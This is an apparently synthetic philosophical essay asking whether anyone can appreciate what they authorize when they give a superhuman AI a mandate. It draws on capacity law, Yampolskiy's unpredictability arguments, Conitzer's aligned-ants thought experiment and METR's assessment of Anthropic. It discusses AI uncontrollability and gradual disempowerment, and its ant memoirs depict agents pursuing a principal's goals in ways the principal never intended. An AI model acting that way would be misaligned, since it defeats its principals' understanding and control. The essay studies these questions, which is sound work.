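# Whether anyone can appreciate what they authorize when they give a mandate to superhuman AI

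## The appreciation criterion and what it means to authorize a superhuman system

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Doctors and courts rely on it when someone agrees to or refuses an operation, a place in a drug trial or a move into a care home. Others must respect the choice of an adult who has capacity, even if the choice is foolish. A relative, a guardian or a court decides for an adult who lacks it.

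Appreciation, one component of decision-making capacity, is the ability to apply information about a choice and its consequences to one's own situation. Clinicians developed this criterion for patients whose illness might prevent them from recognizing the facts of their own case. Healthy, well-informed people may face a similar difficulty when they give broad authority to a superhuman AI system, meaning one more capable than any human in the domain the authority covers. Perhaps nobody, including the system's developers, can grasp how granting this authority would affect their own future. If so, either the criterion does not apply to these grants or the grants are invalid.

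### Capacity and its four abilities

The modern concept of capacity developed alongside informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century, when patients began to make decisions that physicians had previously made for them. Clinicians then needed a fair way to tell which patients could make these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats mistakes in both directions as serious moral failures, because wrongly finding that a patient lacks capacity takes away her power to direct her own life, while wrongly finding that she has it leaves her unprotected when she cannot decide for herself.

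The dominant model of decision-making capacity comes from Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, who divided capacity into four abilities. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) words them as the abilities to express a choice, to understand the relevant information, to appreciate what that information means for one's own situation (especially one's illness and the probable consequences of one's options), and to reason with it to weigh the options logically. A serious enough deficit in any one of these can mean that a patient loses the right to decide. The abilities come in degrees, but the verdict is yes or no because somebody has to hold the final authority.

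A person can understand information without appreciating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She understands what they have told her and can repeat that her feet are gangrenous and that they think she may die. But she does not believe it, and she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

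A Tennessee court dealt with a very similar patient in *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (Todd, 1978). Mary Northern, 72, was in a Nashville hospital with gangrene in both feet. The court put her chance of survival at 5 to 10 percent without amputation and about 50 percent with it. Her court-appointed guardian reported that she had a good memory, spoke coherently and was of sound mind. A psychiatrist, John Griffin, also found her generally lucid, except that she tended to think her feet were black from soot or dirt and did not believe her physicians about the infection. Griffin said that if she had appreciated the danger, heard the doctors' opinions and still refused, he would have thought her able to decide for herself. The court found her incompetent on this question and named a state official who could consent to the amputation in an emergency.

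Judge Drowota (1978), concurring in the same case, stressed that the court was not ruling against unwise choices. If Northern had perceived the state of her feet, and perceived that her doctors were telling her she needed surgery to live, the court would have left the decision to her, however much it conflicted with their advice. A person can therefore pass the appreciation test and still make a choice that nearly everyone else considers a mistake.

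### An ability, judged one decision at a time

Ontario's treatment statute requires a patient to be able to "appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision or lack of decision". The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted the phrase in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the case of a highly intelligent man with bipolar disorder who refused medication because earlier drugs had dulled his thinking. Justice Major, for the majority, held that the law requires the ability to appreciate consequences, not actual appreciation. A patient may fail to appreciate a decision because the doctor explained it badly, so a review board must find out why the patient fails, and may find incapacity only if a mental disorder takes the ability away. The patient does not have to accept the diagnosis, but he must be able to recognize that the condition might be affecting him. The Chief Justice thought the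 same record amply showed that Starson could not appreciate what would happen without treatment, so the test leaves a good deal of room for disagreement even among senior judges.

Existing law is of limited help here because it requires a disorder. England's statute similarly requires that the inability come from an impairment of mind or brain. Under either statute, a healthy person does not lose capacity because she cannot understand an AI system's plans. The question about AI is therefore about the reason behind the criterion. When a patient cannot connect a decision to her own life, her consent does not count. The courts in these cases have not had to decide whether a healthy person's consent fails in the same way when no human being could make the connection.

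The distinction between being able to appreciate a decision and actually appreciating it also applies to AI mandates. A buyer who never reads what an AI system will control has failed to appreciate the purchase, but a better briefing would fix that. Universal failure means that no human principal (the person or body that authorizes an AI system to act for it) can appreciate a given kind of mandate. This is a much stronger condition, and it holds only if no briefing would help and no better-qualified person could appreciate what the buyer cannot.

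Assessors also judge capacity for one decision at a time. Drowota confined the finding about Northern to "this particular question", and Northern remained free to decide other things. For the same reason, clinicians no longer regard the mini-mental state examination as an adequate test of capacity. In that examination, a patient says where she is and counts backwards from 100 by sevens, which measures general orientation and has no connection to the choice at hand. Some theorists also want a higher standard for riskier decisions. If capacity to authorize AI systems is judged the same way, it depends on what a person is authorizing a system to do. She may well appreciate what it means to let a system book her flights but not what it means to let it manage her pension.

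### Three readings of appreciation

Writers on capacity use "appreciation" in at least three senses, and much of the dispute about AI depends on which one is meant.

On the belief reading, patients appreciate the disclosed facts if they accept that those facts are true of themselves. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, reports that assessors usually interpret the requirement this way, but admits that lay people may expect the word to mean something else. Grisso and Appelbaum, as quoted by Hindmarch and colleagues, describe patients whose impaired thinking or emotional state keeps them from accepting that their illness, or the possible consequences of treating it, applies to their own case. On this reading, the doctor predicts the consequences and the patient only has to believe the prediction.

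The anticipation reading requires more of the patient, who must foresee how the decision will affect her. Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, reviewed 23 instruments for assessing consent to treatment and found that they differ on this point. Some, including the MacCAT-T, the interview Grisso and Appelbaum developed, test whether the patient acknowledges her illness and the possible treatments. Others test whether she can anticipate the potential consequences of her decision, and several test both. Kupsch and colleagues left open whether these are different concepts or different ways of testing one.

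The difference between the two readings seldom matters in medical care, because a doctor who knows the usual course of a disease can supply the forecast, and a patient who believes it can anticipate the result. It matters when nobody can give a forecast. Ontario's wording fits the anticipation reading but covers only *reasonably foreseeable* consequences. When hardly any consequences are reasonably foreseeable, a person might pass that test trivially, because there is almost nothing to appreciate, or might fail it outright. The reasoning in *Starson* does not settle which.

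The imagination reading comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that a person must appreciate what possible future states would be like and "feel" like, and must take this into account when deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that this can be a requirement. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people predict their own future feelings badly, so the standard would disqualify too many people and violate the accepted rule that most ordinary adults must pass.

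Hawkins describes a case that shows how far apart these readings can be. Donna, a visual artist in her fifties with diabetes, has already lost one leg and adjusted fully to the loss. She accepts a second amputation calmly. In hospital her husband tells her that he is leaving, and she then refuses everything except comfort care, even routine antibiotics. The assessor finds that she has capacity because she knows what may follow and that it applies to her. She dies of an infection. Donna passes on the belief reading as assessors apply it. She plausibly fails on the imagination reading, because grief has given her a fixed and probably false picture of her future, and she gives no weight to the life she would most likely have. Hawkins concludes that the four abilities are not always sufficient for capacity. Neither she nor most other critics of the model doubt that they are necessary, and the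 problem about AI depends only on their being necessary.

### How judges use the criterion

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, does not contain the word "appreciation". It refers to understanding, retaining, and using or weighing relevant information, and to communicating a decision. According to *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021), the drafters left "appreciation" out on purpose because they expected complications. Kane's team collected the 131 published judgments, up to September 2018, that gave reasons for finding that an adult had or lacked capacity. Nearly all came from the specialist Court of Protection. The team sorted 1,416 passages of reasoning from these judgments into nine categories.

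Appreciation was the largest category, with 585 passages (41 percent), followed by the ability to grasp information or concepts, with 284 (20 percent), and reasoning, with 213 (15 percent). Some of the passages are expert evidence that the judges cited, so the figures describe the reasoning in the judgments more than how the judges themselves think. Published cases also tend to be hard ones. Still, the concept of appreciation evidently returned to English practice without the word. In *Broad concepts and messy realities*, Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) doubt that the concept was ever meant to be excluded, because they found no good evidence that policymakers as a whole wanted this. A 1995 Law Commission report that preceded the Act had twice cited, with approval, a judge's remark that some people can understand information but, because of their disability, cannot believe it.

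The breakdown also suggests that appreciation is more often read as a matter of belief than of anticipation. Well over half of the appreciation passages concern delusions, confabulations (false memories the person takes for real) or a lack of insight into one's condition or care needs, which are mostly failures of belief. In other passages, the failure looks more like one of anticipation, as with a man who could not appreciate, despite overwhelming evidence, that a particular person would never look after him. The ability to imagine or abstract is a separate category with only 113 passages, including one about a woman who struggled to picture herself in a different setting. English courts thus treat imagination as relevant but distinct from appreciation, and they mention it far less often.

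### What a mandate adds

A patient usually consents to a particular procedure, whereas a principal who gives an AI system a mandate authorizes it to pursue a goal or make a class of decisions on the principal's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up a task, because delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work. Delegations differ in, among other things, how coarse the objective is, how much autonomy the system has, how long the task lasts, whether the effects can be undone, and how easy the outcome is to check. Three of these differences, here called breadth, duration and difficulty of reversal, change what the principal has to appreciate.

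A business owner who tells a system to pay one invoice needs to know the amount, the recipient and the state of her account. If she lets it choose all her suppliers, she is authorizing a method of choosing that she will mostly not see in use. Knowing a few facts is then not enough, because she has to appreciate a range of possible outcomes, including some that would never have occurred to her.

A longer mandate widens that range, because later choices depend on earlier ones. A supplier contract in the first year may determine which factory is worth keeping in the fourth. The principal changes too, and in five years her health, family and wishes may differ from what she had in mind when she signed. Tomašev and colleagues describe tasks that last from an instant to days or weeks, so a mandate of several years is well outside what they considered.

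A principal needs to appreciate less of what she authorizes when she can reverse it. If she can cancel the arrangement on Friday and restore everything to its earlier state, she needs to appreciate little more than the harm a bad week could do. Tomašev and colleagues contrast reversible acts, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. The more irreversible acts a mandate permits, the more of its consequences the principal has to appreciate at the outset, because she cannot correct them later. A right to cancel is also less useful than it appears when outcomes are hard to check, because a principal who cannot tell whether the system is doing well cannot tell when to cancel.

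Human law distinguishes authorizing a decision from authorizing someone to decide. Riverview Legal's *Default SDM where no Guardianship Order is in Place* sets out Ontario's separate test for giving a power of attorney for personal care. Part of this test is the ability to understand whether the proposed attorney has a genuine concern for one's welfare. A person can judge the attorney's attitude without knowing which treatments the attorney will later accept or refuse.

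### Two cases

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, the owner of a medium-sized business gives an AI system five years to run the firm and secure her retirement. The system is better at management and finance than any human. It may hire, dismiss, borrow, sign contracts and sell parts of the company. She may end the mandate at any time, but that will not bring back a division the system has sold.

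The criterion already extends to decisions like hers. Ontario's test for managing property also requires the ability to appreciate reasonably foreseeable consequences, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Capacity to Manage Property with Mild Cognitive Impairment* on All About Estates, a Canadian estate law site.

In the other case, the research director of an AI laboratory authorizes a system that surpasses every human in AI research to design its own successor, choosing the architecture, training data and training methods. The director knows the field as well as anyone alive, so if he cannot appreciate this mandate, lack of expertise is not the reason. The medical model also fits his case less well because a patient's decision mainly affects the patient, whereas the successor may affect the laboratory's staff, its customers and many people who have never heard of it. Appreciation concerns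 one's *own* situation, and even if the director fully grasped how the successor would affect his own life, he would have grasped only a small part of what he had authorized.

| Reading | Mary Northern | The business owner | The research director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Accepts that her feet are gangrenous and that she may die | Accepts that the system will control her firm and may lose it | Accepts that the system will make the main design choices and that the risks disclosed to him are real |
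| Anticipation | Foresees the likely course with and without surgery | Foresees where five years of the system's decisions will leave her | Foresees how the successor will behave and what will follow for him and the laboratory |
| Imagination | Grasps what life without feet would be like | Grasps what it would be like to retire on the results, good or bad | Grasps what it would be like to live and work with the successor |

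### Three claims that cannot all be true

The problem these cases raise comes down to three claims. Each has some appeal when taken alone.

1. Valid authorization requires appreciation.
2. No one can appreciate these mandates.
3. Some of these authorizations are valid.

If valid authorization requires appreciation, and no one can appreciate mandates of this kind, then the owner's mandate is not valid, and neither is the director's or any other like it. These two claims therefore contradict the claim that some such mandates are valid. Any two of the three claims are compatible, so giving up one is enough to resolve the contradiction.

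Some responses give up the claim that valid authorization requires appreciation, at least in its full-strength form. They drop the criterion, lower it until people pass, or base validity on limits, outside review or collective decisions instead of the principal's own understanding. Those who keep the criterion and accept that everyone fails it must deny that any of these authorizations is valid, including the owner's. Others could deny that everyone fails. The owner might appreciate her mandate by understanding its goal without its steps, or by clearly accepting that she does not know what will happen.

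The contradiction also depends on "appreciation" meaning the same thing throughout. On the belief reading, it seems doubtful that everyone fails, because the owner can sincerely accept that the system will do things she cannot predict and that she may lose her firm. On the imagination reading, it is much easier to show that everyone fails, but many ordinary patients fail too, and few people think their consent is invalid. The contradiction is most likely to be real on the anticipation reading, because it is reasonable to require people to foresee roughly where their decisions lead, and a superhuman system with a broad mandate may make that impossible for everyone.

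*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and states without a sudden AI takeover, because competitive pressure leads people to willingly hand over one function after another to systems that perform it better. If these handovers are valid, humanity could lose its influence through steps that the people entitled to decide had each agreed to. If they are invalid, the process lacks proper authority even if people took part willingly.

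## The argument that no one can foresee what a superhuman system will do for them

The most direct argument that nobody can appreciate a mandate to a superhuman system comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety. He put it briefly in an interview with the podcast host Steven Bartlett, which the blogger shanzson, in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, quotes. Bartlett had said that he would refuse a drink with a one percent chance of killing him. Yampolskiy replied that superintelligence is worse, because everyone would die and not only the person who chose to drink. He then argued that the people exposed to this risk cannot agree to it:

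1. To consent to something, a person must comprehend what she is consenting to.
2. Superintelligent systems, meaning systems smarter than any human, are unexplainable and unpredictable.
3. A person who agrees to such a system therefore does not know what she is agreeing to.
4. So nobody can consent to it, and this impossibility holds "by definition".

Yampolskiy concludes that developers can never run this experiment ethically. His argument is about all of humanity, most of whom authorize nothing, but it applies equally to a principal. Its second and third steps concern the system, so they don't depend on whether the person is a bystander or has signed the contract.

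The first step is close to the claim that valid authorization requires appreciation, but uses "comprehend" instead of "appreciate". The argument depends on how much a person has to comprehend, which Yampolskiy does not say. In his papers, "unexplainable" and "unpredictable" have narrow technical meanings. The third step follows only if consent requires the kind of comprehension that these meanings rule out.

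### Unexplainable decisions

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system unexplainable if some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of some of a system's decisions.

His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. The system could report all hundred facts and the network's weights, which would be exact but of little use to the applicant. It could instead report only the two facts that counted most, which she would understand. But the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based only on the top two might have been different.

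Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only half as many strings one digit shorter, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a shortened version of whatever produced the decision, some decisions have no exact explanation. A system could make only decisions it can explain, but then it would sometimes have to pass up the best one.

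People might also fail to follow an exact explanation. If a chess program gives up its queen and shows that this forces checkmate in twelve moves, a good player can check the line. Other explanations may be too long for anyone to read or require more intelligence than any human has. Yampolskiy compares this to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. Adults give the child a simplified answer or a false one, and she cannot tell which she got. The business owner with the five-year mandate would have the same trouble whenever she asked the system why it had sold a division.

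Consent, however, has always required far less than complete accuracy. Surgeons do not explain all the physiology to their patients, and the Tennessee court did not expect Mary Northern to know how gangrene destroys tissue. A mortgage applicant who hears the two main reasons for her rejection has learned something true and useful. The counting argument proves only that *some* strings cannot be compressed, and it gives no reason to think that the sale of a division is like one of them. An explanation also usually comes after a decision, while a principal has to appreciate her mandate before the system has decided anything. Yampolskiy's case therefore depends mainly on unpredictability.

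### The proof that decisions are unpredictable

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, uses "unpredictability" to mean that people cannot foresee, exactly and every time, which actions an intelligent system will choose, even if they know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
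3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He still argues this way. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he says he can predict that a smarter system will beat him at chess, but not which moves it will make: "If I could, I would be at that level." Likewise, the developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, knew that their systems would try to win, but not which move the systems would make on a given turn.

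The third step of the proof works only if the person can predict all, or nearly all, of the system's decisions. If she can predict only some of them, she equals the system only in those, and there is no contradiction. For example, a beginner can predict the best chess program's move with certainty when the program is in check and has one legal move. So the proof shows that any given person will fail to predict some of a superintelligence's decisions, but not that she will fail to predict most of them, or the ones that matter to a principal.

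We can make the proof somewhat stronger by imagining that the owner makes every decision in her firm as she predicts the system would. If the system would still do better than she did, the difference must come from the decisions she predicted wrongly. These cannot all be trivial, because they account for the system's whole advantage over her, which is why she wants to hire it. But this only shows that she cannot foresee *how* the system will outdo her, and she might still have a good idea of how likely it is to ruin her.

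Two other gaps in the proof are less serious. If a system is superior only because it is fast, a person could predict any one of its decisions given a year to think about it. This hardly helps an owner, who does not have a year for each decision. The proof also leaves out people who use AI to make their predictions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that the human he has in mind has a pencil and paper, and that adding another AI "seems like cheating". An owner could get her forecast from a second system, as a patient gets one from a doctor, but she would then need some reason to trust that system.

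Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that says no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behavior. The theorem has the same limitation as his proof. It rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still know exactly what a particular program will do.

### Forecasts and their categories

Yampolskiy himself allows for a good deal of foresight. He writes that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible", and he concludes that people can make some predictions about the systems they design. He suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an observer must revise her beliefs after seeing what the system did. As a rule of thumb, he expects this surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. He also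 quotes people who doubt that the future would be unpredictable, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks that one could predict a lot about a world run by superintelligences from the values of the people who created them.

This concession matters because medical consent has always relied on statistical forecasts. Northern's doctors could tell her only her odds with and without surgery, and she would have passed the test if she had appreciated what those odds meant for her. Nobody expects a patient to predict each cut the surgeon makes. If the owner knew that, out of a hundred firms run by such a system for five years, seventy made their owners richer and five went bankrupt, she would know about as much as most surgical patients do.

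One reply is that small errors add up over a long mandate. Suppose the owner can predict each of the system's major decisions with 90 percent accuracy, and the system makes forty of them in five years. If her errors are independent, the probability that she foresees the whole sequence is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. This makes it hard to foresee the course her firm will take. But she can sometimes predict a result without predicting the actions that produce it, because different actions may lead to the same result.

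A better reply is that a forecast needs categories. Doctors can state a survival rate because earlier patients had the same disease and either lived or died. To assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of a mandate, someone first has to list those outcomes, if only in broad terms. If a system has options that no human can conceive of, the list will omit the outcomes of those options, and better statistics will not add them.

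Yampolskiy discusses such options under the name "cognitive uncontainability". A system has this property in a strong form if it can win by means that people did not imagine and would not understand even if they saw them. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both belonged to the same species. In his 2026 interview (The Singju Post), Yampolskiy instead uses the example of squirrels, which have no concept of guns or traps and so could not foresee how humans would kill them all.

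### Ants who give humans a mandate

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, develops this idea much further in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a 2026 book chapter. He sets aside most of the usual worries about superintelligence and assumes that engineers can make it follow whatever instructions people choose. He is concerned that it will have options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". He cannot give an example, because humans can conceive of any option they can describe. So he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as the ants understand them, and he writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans.

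In the first memoir, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ant colonies. They never study anything else, so when the ants start dying of a disease, nobody knows what to do. The later memoirs describe attempts to improve on this arrangement.

The second gives the humans more freedom. They get deep satisfaction from killing an anteater near a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to the ants and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants wanted protection from anteaters, and in a sense they have it. They could not have ruled out the farms in advance because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where people can at least see afterwards what they should have expected. The ants never find out what went wrong, so a right to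 cancel the arrangement would not have helped them.

The third, fourth and fifth memoirs are about a fungus that wipes out colonies, and each restricts the humans in a different way. In the third, the humans may study the world in their spare time but may not change what they do for the ants, so they identify the fungus and go on building bridges. In the fourth, they may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on their own theories as long as the ants can recognize the actions. They may not develop an antifungal treatment, because the ants could not understand it. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but many colonies still collapse.

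These three memoirs are the most relevant to appreciation because they describe what happens when a principal authorizes only what she can follow. The restrictions limit the humans' help to what the ants can understand, and the ants die of something the humans could have cured. A principal who insists on appreciating everything she authorizes may lose most of what the system could do for her.

The sixth memoir lifts nearly all the restrictions but forbids any change to the ants' way of life. The humans spread across the galaxy to protect ant hills on Earth, and the ants never learn that there are other planets. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to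 watch other colonies' development sped up.

Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would be very different from actual ants. The Council might fall back on maximizing the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that choice would reflect its own view of what is good for ants. It is hard to say that the ants authorized anything, because they handed over the power to decide and the Council supplied the values behind the decisions.

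In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the chapter, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli call the problem a "deep epistemic mismatch". This seems right, since the humans in the memoirs are loyal throughout. But the memoirs are not evidence that the gap between people and AI will ever be as wide as the one between ants and people. Conitzer assumes it will be and asks what would follow.

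### How wide the gap has to be

Conitzer suspects that many people who work on alignment have a more modest kind of AI in mind. He lists five possibilities:

- There may not be much further to go. AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still weigh in usefully on its decisions, with a lot of effort and help.
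- AI might have special abilities, such as extraordinary speed or engineering skill, while its general understanding of the world stays below ours in some ways.
- It might be a shallow imitator that copies humans well enough to be effective and dangerous, but sometimes makes odd mistakes that suggest it understood nothing.
- It might not be superintelligent itself but be able to build something that is.
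- It might far surpass us intellectually but lack access to what it is like to be human, in which case people would still have something to tell it.

Conitzer finds the first possibility hard to believe. Humans appeared only recently, so they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence already. People also still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory, a century after physicists developed it. He considers the second possibility more realistic. He assumes throughout that human brains stay roughly as they are, so someone who expects people to merge with AI could reject his conclusion.

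A superhuman AI only has to exceed every human in the domain that its mandate covers. It could do this under most of Conitzer's five possibilities without being to us as we are to ants. Yampolskiy's argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is similarly limited, because he deliberately analyzes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He says that a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully explainable and controllable, and he leaves the cases in between for future work. Many of the mandates that people will want to give are likely to be among these intermediate cases.

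### Why experts would do no better

When a patient cannot follow her surgeon, it is usually because she has no medical training. Someone can brief her, or she can ask a relative who is a doctor. If Yampolskiy and Conitzer are right, neither remedy would work with a superintelligence, because the gap is between the system and any human mind, and training would not close it.

Yampolskiy's proof applies to everyone, including the people who built the system. In his paper on unexplainability, he quotes a writer who distinguishes our inability to follow machine models from a lay person's inability to follow a string theorist. The lay person could in principle study physics, whereas the machine's way of justifying its conclusions is "alien". Yampolskiy himself thinks that some concepts may require more intelligence than the smartest human has, in which case no amount of study would help anyone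 understand them.

His own rule of thumb leaves some room for expertise. If surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, and training narrows that gap a little, an expert should be surprised somewhat less often than a novice. That could matter with a system only slightly better than the best humans, but it would make little difference with one as far above us as Conitzer imagines.

### The owner and the research director

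The owner cannot predict which divisions her system will sell, and she may not be able to follow its reasons. But she has concepts for most of what can happen to her. The firm may grow, shrink, be sold or go bankrupt, and she may retire rich or poor. The system might invent some financial arrangement as strange to her as a credit default swap would have been to a mill owner in 1850. But with enough patience, someone could have explained the swap to him, and he already knew what it meant to lose his mill. Her situation looks more like Conitzer's special abilities than like his ants. She lacks a track record of similar firms, which experience could provide.

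The research director is worse off, because the system he authorizes may not be able to foresee what its successor will do either. Yampolskiy cites Vinge's Principle, that a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. Both the director and the system he authorizes would therefore have to approve the design of a smarter agent without knowing exactly what it will do. Conitzer likewise thinks that an AI able to build a superintelligence would probably know as little as we do about how things look to one. So even a perfectly honest system could not give the director the kind of forecast a doctor gives a patient. Unlike the owner, the director also cannot list the possible outcomes, because the successor's activities need not stay within one field.

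None of this affects appreciation on the belief reading, since an owner who accepts Yampolskiy's argument believes one of the facts an honest seller would disclose to her. It also changes little on the imagination reading, which was already too strict because many ordinary patients would fail it.

The argument has force on the anticipation reading, and how much depends on what a person has to anticipate. If she has to foresee the system's particular decisions, the owner and the director both fail, as would anyone else in their place. If a rough forecast of the results is enough, the director probably still fails, at least if the successor is far more intelligent than any human. The owner may succeed, because neither Yampolskiy's proof nor Conitzer's memoirs rule out a decent estimate of her chances of losing the firm.

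## What developers, experts and users have foreseen so far

If anyone can foresee where a mandate to a superhuman system will lead, it is probably someone who builds such systems. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason to expect this in *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, a 1969 essay about medical research. He argued that researchers should be the first to volunteer for their experiments, because they share the purpose and understand it better than anyone else, which makes their consent the most genuine an experimenter can get. In his view, recruiters should be more reluctant to enlist people who understand less, care less about the goal or are less free to refuse.

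Jonas ranks people by how well they can consent, but even the person ranked highest may not understand enough. A virologist who injects herself with a new vaccine knows the biology as well as anyone, yet she runs the experiment because she does not know what the vaccine will do. By Jonas's rule, the research director is the best person to authorize an AI system to design its successor, but his authorization could still fail if even he understands too little.

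People have made enough predictions about AI to test whether developers and experts foresee more than others. Someone may correctly predict what AI systems will be able to do and still be wrong about how they will change society or her own life. Appreciation concerns the effects on her own life, but most forecasting records concern capabilities, because benchmark results settle those predictions clearly by a known date.

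### Forecasts by outside experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how accurately people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 on long-term risks to humanity. The participants included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. In 2025 the Institute checked the forecasts that had come due. The superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists 8.6 percent. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the specialists 24.6 percent.

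The specialists did better, as Jonas would have expected, but both groups greatly underestimated the pace of progress. A low forecast for something that later happens is not necessarily a mistake, since events with a probability of 8.6 percent should happen about one time in twelve. Four forecasts that all missed in the same direction are harder to excuse, but they should count as fewer than four separate failures because a single burst of progress in language models could have caused all four misses.

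Forecasts of social effects take longer to check. In 2025 the Institute began regularly surveying a panel of several hundred AI specialists. The median specialist expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, and that 15 percent of adults would use AI every day for companionship or emotional support. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and even if they prove accurate, they cover only the effects that somebody thought to ask about. Conitzer's ants had the same difficulty with categories in a far more extreme form.

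### What Anthropic knew about its own progress

Developers have data that outside forecasters lack, so they should at least know how fast their own systems are improving. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examining this for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

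The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

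In August, Anthropic had publicly made a more modest claim, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version of the same risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

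The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to this number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra also notes that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

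The August report was a minor failure of foresight. The gap between 1.97 and "less than two" is tiny compared with METR's own uncertainty, and the private version shows that Anthropic knew it might be past two. The public version left out most of that doubt. This is a problem for someone like the business owner, who would have only the public version, but it is not evidence that the research director could not have known.

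A more serious difficulty for the director is that nobody at Anthropic could say with confidence why progress had sped up. According to Brinsa, the staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

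These people were trying to explain a year they had just lived through, and they had the company's records. The director has to predict what happens next, so he needs to know why the company sped up. If it sped up because it hired more people, progress should slow when hiring slows, but if AI was responsible, each new model may speed up work on the next.

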